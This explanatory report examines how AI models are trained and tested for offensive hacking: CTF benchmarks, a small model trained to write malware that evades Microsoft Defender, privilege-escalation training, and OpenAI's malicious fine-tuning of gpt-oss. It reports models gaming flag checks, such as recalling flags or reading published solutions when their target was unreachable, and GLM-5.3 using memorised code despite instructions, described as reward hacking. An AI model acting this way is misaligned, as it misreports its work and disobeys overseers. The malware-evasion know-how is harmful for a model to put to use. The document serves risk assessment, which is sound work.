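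The test should also include whole families of tasks that the specialist never trained on, since familiarity with a type of task may raise its score on new examples of that type. Live competitions offer fresh problems and human teams to compare against. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5, a general-purpose model, in one of that year's hardest events. It finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and one place behind the team ranked third in the world. After people publish solutions to an event's problems, later models can no longer take the same test on equal terms.

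Cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If a small specialist costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, each success costs $20. A generalist that costs $15 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs about $16.67 per success, so it is cheaper overall even though each attempt costs more. This calculation leaves out the cost of training the specialist, which matters less as the number of attempts grows.

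AISI's per-task costs, $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, cover only tasks that both models solved every time. This keeps failures from distorting the costs but leaves out harder tasks, where a cheap model may need many attempts. AISI also priced a cyber range run of 100 million tokens at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, whether or not the attempt succeeds. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer open-weight model, AISI gave a cost per successful attack of about $42. It gave no comparable figure for the closed model it tested alongside, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

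### Getting the flag without the attack

A correct flag proves that the model obtained the right string of text, but not how. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 public challenges. Two language models labelled the steps, and people settled the doubtful cases. Of the 1,056 flags recovered, 72.9% followed an attack that the model had visibly carried out. Another 10.9% came from reasoning that human reviewers verified. The remaining 171 flags (16.2%) had neither kind of support.

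In 151 of those cases, the flag was exposed somewhere the model could read it. Only 17 involved memory or an outside source. DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to run, but it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the website it was supposed to attack, so it found the organisers' published solution and read the flag there. The flag check counted both attempts as successes even though neither model had access to its target.

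When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by a visible attack, every model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%. The ranking of models also changed, with a correlation of 0.60 with the original ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. This count is probably too strict, since it also excludes flags that models legitimately worked out by reasoning. The labels are fairly reliable. Security researchers who judged a sample without seeing the labels agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the cases where a flag appeared without a demonstrated attack.

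Catching the unsupported flags seems to require a person or another model to follow the whole record. A keyword check on the command that first revealed the flag marked 28.2% of the attack-backed cases as suspicious and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it barely distinguished them. The problem also affects training, because some projects fine-tune models on successful attempts after checking only the flag.

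Published solutions probably inflate scores on old challenges. Milner and colleagues cite an earlier test, *CTFusion*, in which agents scored 14.4% on a reused set of challenges and 6.3% on live ones. Some of that gap may exist because the live challenges were harder. In the same test, web search raised one agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its flags came from public solutions. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3's web access to a few essential sites for this reason.

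A model tested without internet access can still use code it memorised in training. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had inserted into open-source programs. A model that has memorised the original code can compare it with the altered version instead of analysing the program. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. In some runs it gave an early clue, and in others it supported a finding the model had already made, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of the successes were false.

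That test did not forbid using remembered code. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. Irregular considers this reward hacking and warns that rewarding such answers in training could reinforce the behavior. It has also seen closed models use remembered code to find flaws, so the problem isn't limited to GLM-5.3 or to open-weight models. The result of 3 of 13 attack scenarios came from a different test, and the memory findings don't by themselves cast doubt on it.

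### Networks without defenders

"The Last Ones" has no security staff who respond to an intrusion and no defensive software. A model isn't penalized for setting off alerts and can retry until it runs out of tokens. A successful run therefore cannot show whether the model could stay hidden or finish before somebody cut off its access. The range was also designed with a path to the goal, whereas an attacker on a real network doesn't know whether one exists.

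AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. Two OpenAI models, tested with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This is strong evidence that the best models no longer need a planted route. AISI also used three new ranges with stronger security in its December tests of open-weight models, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

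Stronger controls do not replace people who investigate alerts and change the network during an attack. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for RAND, that assessments now probably need such defenders because models have outgrown simpler settings. Tests with live defenders are much more complex and expensive to build. Their results also depend on the defenders' skill, so a specialist model's result is not directly comparable with a generalist model's if the two faced different teams.

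## What did the 2025 malware experiment show?

In 2025 a specialist at the security-testing firm Outflank trained a small open-weight model, for about $1,500, to write malware that evades Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a leading commercial endpoint detection product for organisations. About 8% of the model's attempts fully evaded the product, compared with about 1% or less for the general-purpose models he tested. This is good evidence that cheap training can greatly improve a small model at one narrow task, but much weaker evidence that such models make attacks on well-defended organisations more likely to succeed.

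### One specialist and a small model

Kyle Avery presented the work in August 2025 at Black Hat USA, a large security conference in Las Vegas. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* lists him as the firm's Principal Offensive Specialist Lead. Outflank is a red team. Clients hire its penetration testers to find out whether their defences would detect a competent intruder, so its work routinely involves getting past security software.

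Core Security's *Training Specialist Models* (2025), the announcement for Avery's talk, also argues that the large AI laboratories concentrate on broad fields such as mathematics and competitive programming. It says they neglect niche tasks, especially ones they forbid their customers to attempt, which leaves an opening for small teams and independent researchers.

He got the idea from DeepSeek's published account of its R1 model, according to Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time*. Reinforcement learning also suited the task because he had trouble obtaining enough malware for a model to imitate. He started from Qwen 2.5, a family of general-purpose open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The finished model had 7 billion parameters, while R1 has almost a hundred times as many.

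The work took about three months. Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* puts the training cost at about $1,500, and Windows Central gives a range of $1,500 to $1,600. Either figure is about 0.5% of what DeepSeek itemised for R1. Neither includes Avery's time, and three months of a senior specialist's salary would far exceed $1,500. A criminal group could not simply buy the same result without someone of Avery's skill.

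### What the 8% means

The most informative comparison is between Avery's model and the untrained Qwen model it started from. Avery said that the untrained model wrote malware that worked "one in a thousand times, maybe", and that even then the malware didn't evade anything. After training, about 80 attempts in a thousand produced a program that worked and went undetected. Because the starting model was the same, training is by far the most likely explanation for the difference.

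The success rates reported for other companies' models are less consistent. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's AI succeeded less than 1% of the time and DeepSeek's less than 0.5%. Windows Central gives 1.1% for DeepSeek's R1, although both outlets cite the same interview with Avery in the trade publication Dark Reading. Avery's model succeeded at least seven times as often as DeepSeek's on either figure, and more than eight times as often as Anthropic's.

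Part of that gap may reflect refusals, and neither press account explains how Avery counted them. TechRadar's *Experts tried to get AI to create malicious security threats* reports that in later tests by the security company Netskope, GPT-5 gave the testers non-malicious alternatives to the code they had asked for. Code like that would count as a failure in a test of evasion, even if the model was able to write code that evaded detection.

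A ratio can also be large when the absolute rate is low. The table treats attempts as independent and uses the upper limits from Tom's Hardware for the two general-purpose models.

| Model | Success per attempt | Average attempts per success | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avery's model | 8% | 12.5 | 57% | 98% |
| Anthropic's model | under 1% | over 100 | under 10% | under 39% |
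| DeepSeek's model | under 0.5% | over 200 | under 5% | under 22% |

An 8% success rate is useful to an attacker who can test malware privately against a security product, because generating another program takes little time and the attacker can discard the failures and deploy a sample that passed. An attacker who instead tried the model's programs one after another on a defended network would fail between 11 and 12 times on average before the first success. Some of those programs wouldn't run, but any of the other failures might raise an alarm and end the attack.

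The successful programs may have resembled one another, in which case the attempts were not independent. Microsoft could then learn to catch most of them from a few samples, and the success rate would fall more suddenly than if the programs differed a great deal. The press accounts give only the overall rate, so they don't show how similar the programs were.

They also don't give the number of programs tested, so the precision of the 8% is unknown. Eight successes in 100 attempts would give a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5% to 15%, while 80 in 1,000 would narrow it to roughly 6% to 10%. Measuring very low rates takes even more attempts. A model that failed 200 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 1.5%, so a reliable figure of "less than 0.5%" requires at least several hundred attempts.

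### How far the result extends

Avery measured evasion of only one product, Defender. Candid Wüest, a researcher at the security company xorlab, discussed the experiment at Black Hat Europe later in 2025. In xorlab's *From Vibe Hacking to Agentic Threats*, he accepts that the method works at least some of the time but adds that success drops quickly when the malware has to evade several tools. If a second product also missed 8% of the programs, independently of Defender, only 0.64% would get past both. The true figure could be higher, because products share some methods and may miss the same programs, or lower, because the model had learned to evade only Defender.

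Defender's performance also depends on how an organisation runs it. *Is Microsoft Defender Enough?*, a commentary from the independent testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, notes that the consumer version relies heavily on Microsoft's cloud service. In a March 2026 test against 10,000 samples, this version was among the best products when connected to the internet. Offline, it detected 89.2% of the samples, while several competitors detected 98.6%. Avery tested the business version, which is a different product, but a single evasion rate is still unlikely to hold for every customer and configuration.

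Defender also keeps changing. At the same conference, Microsoft announced a prototype AI agent that takes suspicious files apart and decides whether they are malicious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Debuts AI Agent Able to Reverse Engineer Malware*. The announcement does not prove that Defender would now catch Avery's programs, but because of changes like this, a rate measured in mid-2025 can't be assumed to hold in late 2026. The general-purpose models he used for comparison have changed even more since the experiment.

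In AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection (ATP) Test 2025* (2025), each of six business security products blocked at least eight of 15 advanced attacks prepared by hand, which was enough for certification. A certified product could therefore have missed as many as seven, or 47%. That figure is not directly comparable with the 8% evasion rate in Avery's work, because Microsoft's product was not one of the six and a complete targeted attack is different from a single generated program. Still, an 8% rate would not surprise the professionals who run such tests. Avery's work was new in that a small, cheaply trained model produced the programs.

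Ordinary malware gets through far less often. AAP's *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* lists Microsoft among the companies whose business products passed AV-Comparatives' July 2026 assessment, which required a score of at least 90% in each of two protection tests. A product that missed 8% of the samples could still have passed, so Microsoft's pass doesn't contradict Avery's result.

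The task covers only a small part of an attack. An attacker still has to get the program onto a victim's computer, avoid notice while using it and find something worth stealing. In the Tom's Hardware article, Nathaniel Mott called the research a "somewhat proficient proof of concept". He was more worried about criminals using leaked red-team tools, and about the damage that can follow when one employee is tricked.

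### Replications and later measurements

No independent team appears to have published a replication, and Microsoft does not appear to have responded publicly to the experiment. The only source for the 8% figure is therefore Avery, who built the model and works at a firm whose business is getting past defences. Avery had a professional reason to want an impressive result, though a firm inflating its figures would probably have chosen a higher one. By comparison, dark-web advertisements for a criminal chatbot called FraudGPT promised undetectable malware, according to IT Brew's report from the same conference, *At Black Hat, security pros say defenders have AI edge against adversaries* (2025).

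Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) says that attackers use language models to write or debug malware, among other tasks, and that people still choose the targets and decide what to deploy. It is a general account of how AI speeds up attackers' work and saves labour, and it neither confirms nor disputes that a specially trained model could evade Defender.

The most detailed later measurement is in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, ranging from code that a language model had partly written to ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in its filename, and searched for them on customers' computers. Only 12 of the samples had appeared there, and all 12 had set off alerts. SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*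 concluded from this that AI helps attackers build and vary their tools faster but does not make the tools harder to catch.

That conclusion may well be right for the malware in the collection, but it is weak evidence about a model like Avery's. The records from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025, so they end before his talk. Unit 42 was also measuring its own company's product. It searched for exact copies of files that researchers already knew about, so it would have missed a newly generated program that nobody had noticed.

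Unit 42 also looked at only 12 samples, and seven were variants of a single ransomware program, so the effective sample was even smaller. If each sample had an 8% chance of escaping detection, all 12 would still set off alerts about 37% of the time. The result therefore rules out a high evasion rate for the malware Unit 42 looked at, but not one of 8%.

In June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* also reported a researcher's view that many of the AI-generated exploits and malware found in real use "just aren't that good right now". Both findings can be true, because such reports describe what typical criminals produce, while Avery's experiment concerned what a skilled person could produce after three months of work on one problem.

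### Whether to publish such work

The announcement of Avery's talk promised that the trained model would be released alongside it. Publishing the finding and publishing the model that produced it raise separate questions.

Security researchers have argued for years about whether to release work that attackers could misuse. *Why we release our security research* is one of the fuller defences of openness. Researchers at the security firm Endgame, which later joined Elastic, wrote it in February 2019, just after OpenAI had withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. They had themselves released work on evading malware detectors, including work that used reinforcement learning. They argued that exposing weaknesses helps defenders fix them, and that open release lets others catch results that depend on a few hand-picked examples. They also pointed out that attackers had easier and cheaper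 ways to get past defences than the methods Endgame had published.

Each of these arguments applies to Avery's work to some extent. Before his talk, a company could reasonably have assumed that training a model to evade its security software would take a large laboratory. Now it has a cost and a success rate to plan around. An outside check would be especially valuable because only Avery has reported the result, but the promise of openness does not seem to have led to a published replication.

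The same essay also contains much of the case against release. It warned that nobody can put a dangerous model "back in the bottle". It said that governments would likely be able to reproduce GPT-2 anyway, but that the model should probably not go to every unskilled attacker on the internet. The same distinction applies to Avery's project, which mainly required expert labour. A capable group could repeat the work for a modest sum. Releasing the model would also give it to less capable groups that could not, sparing them the three months of work and the need for an expert.

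The usual rules for disclosing software flaws offer only partial protection against a model that writes new malware. Under those rules, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor, waits for a repair and then publishes. The Endgame researchers recommended giving affected companies early notice and time to respond, and holding a debate that includes people with no stake in the release. With such a model, however, the vendor has no single flaw to repair. Microsoft could improve its detection of the programs it had seen, but somebody with the model could produce more or train it further against the improved product.

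By 2026 some people thought that withholding any one model would achieve little. A Lawfare article that June argued that freely available open-weight models had become extremely useful for various offensive tasks, and agreed with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that nobody could still keep such abilities from malicious users. If so, a 7-billion-parameter specialist from the previous year adds little to what attackers can already get. But the argument is weaker for a model trained on exactly the kind of task that general-purpose models did badly, and Avery gave their poor performance as the reason for building one.

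Developers can also share a model without publishing its weights. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its flagship model fine-tuned for security work, to vetted companies and researchers. The Endgame essay proposed a similar approach for dangerous research: outside reviewers would check the science, and the author would publish a report with a way to reduce the risk. Outflank could have given the model on those terms to Microsoft and a few independent testers, who could have checked the 8% and used the programs to improve detection. The public would still have learned what the training cost and how well it worked. The case for publishing the results is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing the weights.

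## How much does training help on hacking exercises?

Training has made small open-weight models much better at hacking exercises that resemble the ones they practised on. The gains on unfamiliar exercises have been smaller and less consistent. The clearest evidence comes from *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, TU Wien, 2026), in which researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to take control of Linux machines. Its success rate rose from 40.8% to 93.3%, but it rarely solved the one kind of exercise that the researchers had kept out of its training.

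### A small model on 12 Linux exercises

Normann and his co-authors wanted a model that could do security work reliably on a single consumer graphics card. A company testing its own machines may not want to send details about them to an outside provider, which rules out most leading models.

The exercises involve privilege escalation. The model starts with an ordinary user account and has to gain access to root, the account that controls the whole machine, by finding a mistake in the machine's configuration. Intruders face this problem after breaking into a machine, so the exercises don't test whether a model could break in from outside. A program can check whether the model succeeded because only root can read a certain secret.

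The researchers first fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 4B to imitate successful attempts by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger open-weight model, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The final test used 12 exercises that played no part in training or in choosing between versions. Each model attempted every exercise ten times, with up to 60 rounds per attempt, where a round is one response from the model plus the commands it runs. The main measure was success within the first 20 rounds.

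| Model | Success within 20 rounds | Cost per 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 40.8% | $4.14 |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation | 79.2% | $2.69 |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation and reinforcement learning | 93.3% | $2.13 |
| Gemma 4 31B, untrained | 80.8% | about $12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model it imitated | 99.2% | $4.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $175.90 |

These gains are unlikely to be due to chance. With 120 attempts per model, the 95% confidence intervals are about 71% to 86% after imitation and 87% to 97% after reinforcement learning. But the attempts cover only 12 exercises, so these intervals understate the uncertainty for Linux machines in general.

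The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. The researchers repeated the test with one detailed prompt and two shorter ones. The untrained model succeeded 42.1% of the time with the detailed prompt but only 21.7% with the shortest, while the final model succeeded between 88.3% and 91.7% of the time across all three. Training therefore replaced some of the guidance that a detailed prompt gives.

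The round limit affects how the models compare. Within five rounds, the small model succeeded in 78.3% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 66.7%, but by round 20 Claude had succeeded in every attempt. DeepSeek V3.2, an older general-purpose model, rose from 52.5% within 20 rounds to 92.5% within 60. A tight limit seems to favour a specialised model already trained to look for particular mistakes, but a general-purpose model can catch up if it has enough rounds to explore.

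An earlier study gave the same 12 exercises to a professional penetration tester with seven years of experience, who solved about 75% of them in roughly five minutes each. The tester worked under different limits, so the comparison is rough. Because every machine in the benchmark had a flaw, the results don't show whether the trained model would stop after a reasonable effort on a secure machine or report flaws that aren't there.

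### What the small model saves

Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 83 times as much per success as the trained model, but the difference is only 17 cents. Normann and colleagues put the cost of training at $121, which the savings would cover after roughly 700 successes. The $121 includes computing for the reported training runs but not the researchers' time.

The saving is much smaller compared with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which solved 99.2% of attempts with no extra training and cost only about a quarter of a cent more per success. At that rate, the small model would need about 47,000 successes to recover the $121. The small model's bigger advantage is that it fits on a consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, whereas the weights of DeepSeek V4 Flash take up about 160 gigabytes. Someone able to rent a larger machine or willing to use an outside provider would have little financial reason to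 train a specialist model for this task.

### What imitation and reinforcement learning each add

At TU Wien, imitation raised the number of successful attempts from 49 to 95 out of 120, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 112. Imitation contributed 46 of the 63 extra successes, but it came first, when there were more failures left to fix. It removed 65% of the untrained model's failures, and reinforcement learning removed 68% of the rest, so by this measure the two stages did about equally well.

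Reinforcement learning mostly made the model reliable at exercises it could already solve some of the time. After imitation training, the model solved one exercise in five of ten attempts and another in four of ten, and it often ran out of rounds. After reinforcement learning, it solved both every time. These two exercises account for 11 of the 17 extra successes, which supports the view that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies existing abilities.

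The TU Wien results don't show how well reinforcement learning would have worked without imitation. In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained a model with 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning in two stages, first on recorded expert attacks and then in live exercises, and tested the stages separately. For comparison, they also trained a version that only imitated the experts. They tested the models on AutoPenBench, which has 33 penetration-testing tasks, and Cybench, which has 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in three attempts.

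| Training | AutoPenBench tasks solved, of 33 | Cybench tasks solved, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Imitation of experts | 1 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on expert records | 3 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning in live exercises | 3 | 4 |
| Both stages of reinforcement learning | 8 | 6 |

Imitation alone did not help here, and it reduced the share of intermediate steps the model completed. Each of the two stages of reinforcement learning helped a little, and using both helped most. The rise from one task to eight on AutoPenBench is probably real, but a difference of three tasks on Cybench could easily be due to chance. Some of the training material also came from a platform that had created some of Cybench's challenges, so the training and the test were not fully independent.

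Imitation worked well in the TU Wien study and not at all in the *Pentest-R1* experiment, and one likely reason is the difference in examples. The TU Wien model imitated another model's attempts at similar exercises with the same tools, including its dead ends and recoveries. The *Pentest-R1* model imitated cleaned-up accounts by human experts, whose reasoning another language model had filled in afterwards. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

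Other researchers have had success with imitation alone. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 on a few hundred successful attempts by larger open-weight models and measured success per attempt on three sets of capture-the-flag challenges. The average score of the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, rose from 22.0% to 31.9%, equivalent to solving about 103 of the 323 challenges instead of 71. Half of the extra solves came from InterCode-CTF, a set written for high-school students, where the score rose from 65.9% to 83.5%. On the university-level set, the score was still only 10.4% after training, up from 4.7%.

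Zhuo and his colleagues also compared these models with those of Cyber-Zero, an earlier project that trained the same three sizes of Qwen3 on synthetic records of attempts. Cyber-Zero's largest model averaged 33.4%, slightly more than CTF-Dojo's, but CTF-Dojo used only about 5% as many examples. This suggests that training on a small number of attempts checked in a working environment can help nearly as much as training on a large number of synthetic ones. Scores also rose fairly steadily as the researchers added examples, so more examples might have improved CTF-Dojo's models further.

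A model trained by imitation can match, on average, the models it learns from. CTF-Dojo's largest model scored 31.9%, while the two models that supplied its training examples scored 30.3% and 24.5%. It could match them because it learned only from their successful attempts. In this kind of training, however, an attempt counts as successful if it produces the right flag, regardless of how. Milner and colleagues found in their own study that many flags were obtained without a demonstrated attack, and they point out that nobody examined how CTF-Dojo's training attempts obtained their flags. Some of the examples may therefore have taught shortcuts.

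### Learning to use the tools

Some of the benefit of training comes from better working habits. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) used reinforcement learning without an imitation stage to train Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to solve cryptographic puzzles with Python code. At first, the model often wrote code that would have worked and then made up an answer without running it.

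The model made most of its gains in formatting answers and running code without errors early in training. Its success rate on the puzzles grew more slowly, from about 10% to 30% over the whole run. A model that waits for its program's output will solve more puzzles even if it has learned no cryptography, so a higher score is only partly evidence of new security knowledge.

The model trained without hints solved 88% of unseen puzzles at least once in eight attempts. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's text gives a starting score of 35%, while its tables imply 10%. The improvement is large either way, but the trained model was still unreliable. It solved only 24% of the puzzles in five or more of the eight attempts, up from 2% before training.

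OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, scored 92% and 38% on the same two measures with no special training. The comparison may make the small model look better than it is, because the paper describes that model's scores after training as results on the easier puzzles, while o3's scores cover a mix of easy, medium and hard ones.

### Training compared with trying again

An attacker with a small budget has other ways to improve a model. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton (2025) measured how much an attacker could gain from eight hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. They started with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved 58% of 36 high-school-level challenges on the first attempt. The extra computing time raised its success rate by more than 40% relative to that baseline, to above 81%. In *The “Bubble” of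 Risk*, Wei puts the cost at about $36.

This result is mostly not about training. The researchers tried five methods:

- giving the model more attempts
- allowing more rounds in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after a failure
- having it redesign the workflow around it
- fine-tuning it on its own successful attempts

Only the last method changes the model's weights, by training the model to imitate its own successes. The largest gain came from rewriting the instructions. Part of the headline figure also comes from allowing several attempts, whereas the baseline counts only the first.

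After fine-tuning on only 33 of its own successful attempts, the model did better than the original on new challenges from the same competition. Longer training made it more likely to solve the practice challenges on the first attempt. But on both practice and new challenges, it became less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts, because its attempts had become too similar.

Retrying with better instructions uses few resources, but an attacker who gets only one chance at a live system has to prepare the model in advance. Fine-tuning is one way to do this, but the practice tasks and repeated testing it requires use up much of a small budget.

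### How far the gains carry over

Ten of the 12 exercises at TU Wien were based on types of mistakes that the model had seen in training, but with different programs, passwords and file locations. The final model solved these in all 100 attempts. An eleventh exercise had no close counterpart in training, but the untrained model could already solve it.

The researchers had withheld the twelfth family entirely. In this exercise, the model must escape a container, a closed-off environment within a machine, and take control of the machine. It succeeded in two of ten attempts, and those eight failures were its only ones in the whole test. Allowing 60 rounds instead of 20 added one success. In every failed attempt, the model recognised the opening but could not exploit it fully.

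This is good evidence that the model learned more than the exact exercises it practised on, since none of the test machines had appeared in training. It is weaker evidence about whether the skill transfers to new kinds of flaw, because two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 6% to 51%, and another withheld family might have been easier or harder.

In *unix-ctf*, by Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues at the company Vmax (2026), each exercise hides a string on a Linux machine, and the solver has to know the right feature of the system to recover it. The researchers withheld 15 families of exercises from training. They trained one version of Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning alone and gave another a short round of imitation first, mainly to teach it the required format. On the withheld families, the untrained model solved 11.6% of exercises, the version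 trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 27.6%, and the version that started with imitation solved 43.6%. This shows that skills can carry over to new families when the format and tools stay the same.

The ranking reversed on InterCode-CTF, which Bradway's group had not built. The version trained by reinforcement learning alone rose from 23 to 32 challenges out of 100, while the version that had done best on the withheld families stayed at 23 because it solved some new challenges but could no longer solve some old ones. The researchers trained each version only once, and a difference of nine challenges in 100 could be chance. The reversal may therefore not be reliable, but it is still a reason not to judge the versions by a single test.

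The cryptography study had similarly uneven results on picoCTF, a set of 120 challenges that also covers websites, forensics and other subjects. Muzsai and his co-authors trained three versions of the model with different numbers of hints. All three scored between 88% and 90% on unseen puzzles of the type they had practised, but only the two that had received hints improved clearly on picoCTF.

| Trained version | Closer test | More distant test |
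|---|---|---|
| Normann and colleagues, final model | 100 of 100 attempts (familiar families) | 2 of 10 attempts (withheld family) |
| Bradway and colleagues, reinforcement learning only | 11.6% → 27.6% (withheld families) | 23% → 32% (InterCode-CTF) |
| Bradway and colleagues, imitation first | 11.6% → 43.6% (withheld families) | 23% → 23% (InterCode-CTF) |
| Muzsai and colleagues, with hints | 10% or 35% → 90% (unseen puzzles) | 7% or 10% → 18% (picoCTF) |
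| Muzsai and colleagues, without hints | 10% or 35% → 88% (unseen puzzles) | 7% or 10% → 8% (picoCTF) |

The model's tools could not efficiently handle the files that came with 95 of the 120 challenges in the picoCTF test. This left little room for improvement and partly explains the low scores.

Muzsai and his colleagues also report transfer to a multiple-choice cryptography test, where one version's score within eight attempts rose from 4% to 19% and the other two did not improve. This is weak evidence of improved cryptography skill. The questions had four to eight options, so if one option was correct, random guessing would find it at least once in eight attempts on 66% to 90% of questions. A score of 19% suggests that the model usually failed to give a usable answer, and that the gain came largely from giving usable answers more often.

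Longer training can make a model worse at exercises it wasn't trained on. Researchers at TU Wien ran four versions of the reinforcement learning stage and regularly tested each on new exercises. Success on the new exercises peaked and then fell by 3 to 15 percentage points. The decline was visible only in these tests, because success on the training exercises stayed high throughout. In a test of 100 attempts, a fall of 3 points could be noise, but a fall of 15 probably isn't.

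### What the starting model contributes

A better starting model can help as much as special training. Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose open-weight model from Google, has nearly eight times as many parameters as the TU Wien model. With no security training from the researchers, it did about as well as the small model did after imitation training, and it escaped from the container in all ten attempts. Normann and colleagues suggest that the small model had too little knowledge of containers. Reinforcement learning could not make up for this because none of its exercises covered them.

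Size alone does not explain the differences. The trained model with 4 billion parameters reached 93.3%, while Qwen3 14B, from the same family, reached only 51.7% without training. For a narrow, well-defined task, training can therefore help more than using a model several times larger.

CTF-Dojo reported smaller gains on a broader mix of challenges. Training added 5.6 percentage points for the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and 9.9 points for the one with 32 billion. The trained 8B model scored 18.9%, slightly below the untrained 14B model's 20.1%. The trained 14B model scored 25.7%, above the untrained 32B model's 22.0%. On these tests, training helped about as much as moving up one model size. The 32B model had the highest score before training and also gained the most, so a stronger start doesn't necessarily mean a smaller benefit.

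These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. The leading open-weight models now have hundreds of billions or more, and there is less evidence on how much security training adds to models of that size. Xiaomi included security tasks in the reinforcement learning of its latest models, and *MiMo-V2.6* reports that their scores on the company's own security benchmark rose steadily during training. The same training also covered coding, general and visual tasks, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the security tasks. OpenAI trained gpt-oss specifically on capture-the-flag challenges, and Wallace and colleagues found that this added little.

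## Why did OpenAI's worst-case training add so little?

In August 2025 OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as good at hacking as possible, but the extra training barely improved its test scores. The model had probably already learned most of what hacking exercises teach during its original training. The tests were also poorly suited to detecting the kind of improvement such training usually brings. The result is therefore stronger evidence that gpt-oss-120b was still weak at hacking than that specialised training doesn't work.

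### The assumed attacker

Developers had usually judged the risk of an open-weight release by how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the model as released, which a determined attacker will modify. They therefore fine-tuned the model for harmful tasks themselves before the release, and proposed this malicious fine-tuning as a test that other developers could also use.

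The hypothetical attacker has technical skill and good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect hacking exercises, and has perhaps a seven-figure sum in US dollars to spend on chip time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $4.2 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. The attacker could spend about as much on chips as the original training run cost, but could not spend as much on the research behind it. OpenAI also used its own training system for reasoning models, which few attackers could match.

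The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in cryptography, reverse engineering, website attacks and other skills. The challenges came from high-school and university competitions and from a set without a difficulty label. The model could browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites with published solutions and saw no cheating through the browser. They used another set of challenges, Cybench, only to decide when to stop training. They held back the professional-level challenges and five cyber ranges for the final test.

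### What the tests found

OpenAI's main measure was whether a model solved a challenge at least once in 12 attempts. On the professional challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the error margin, so the training may have helped a little or not at all. According to the model card, the trained version scored three percentage points below o3, a closed general-purpose model that OpenAI had released earlier that year.

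Without hints, every model, including o3, scored zero on the cyber ranges, though OpenAI rated four of the five as easy. OpenAI's paper implies that models had some success with hints, while its model card says that no model solved any range even with them. The two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the difference.

According to the model card, OpenAI ran 30 trials on each of the five ranges. The trained model failed all 150. Thirty failures on one range are compatible with a true success rate of about 10% there, but 150 failures make it unlikely that the rate was that high on every range. This is good evidence that the model could not reliably carry out a whole attack. The failures don't indicate how much the training helped, because a model can improve a good deal at the separate steps and still never complete an attack.

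The researchers also tried other ways to raise the scores. They had gpt-oss imitate successful attempts by a predecessor of o3, then had it reword those attempts and imitate the reworded versions. In another experiment, the model proposed several next actions at each step and picked the one it judged best. None added more than four percentage points, which was not enough to bring gpt-oss level with o3.

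An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how far that would go, the researchers fitted this curve to the scores on the professional challenges:

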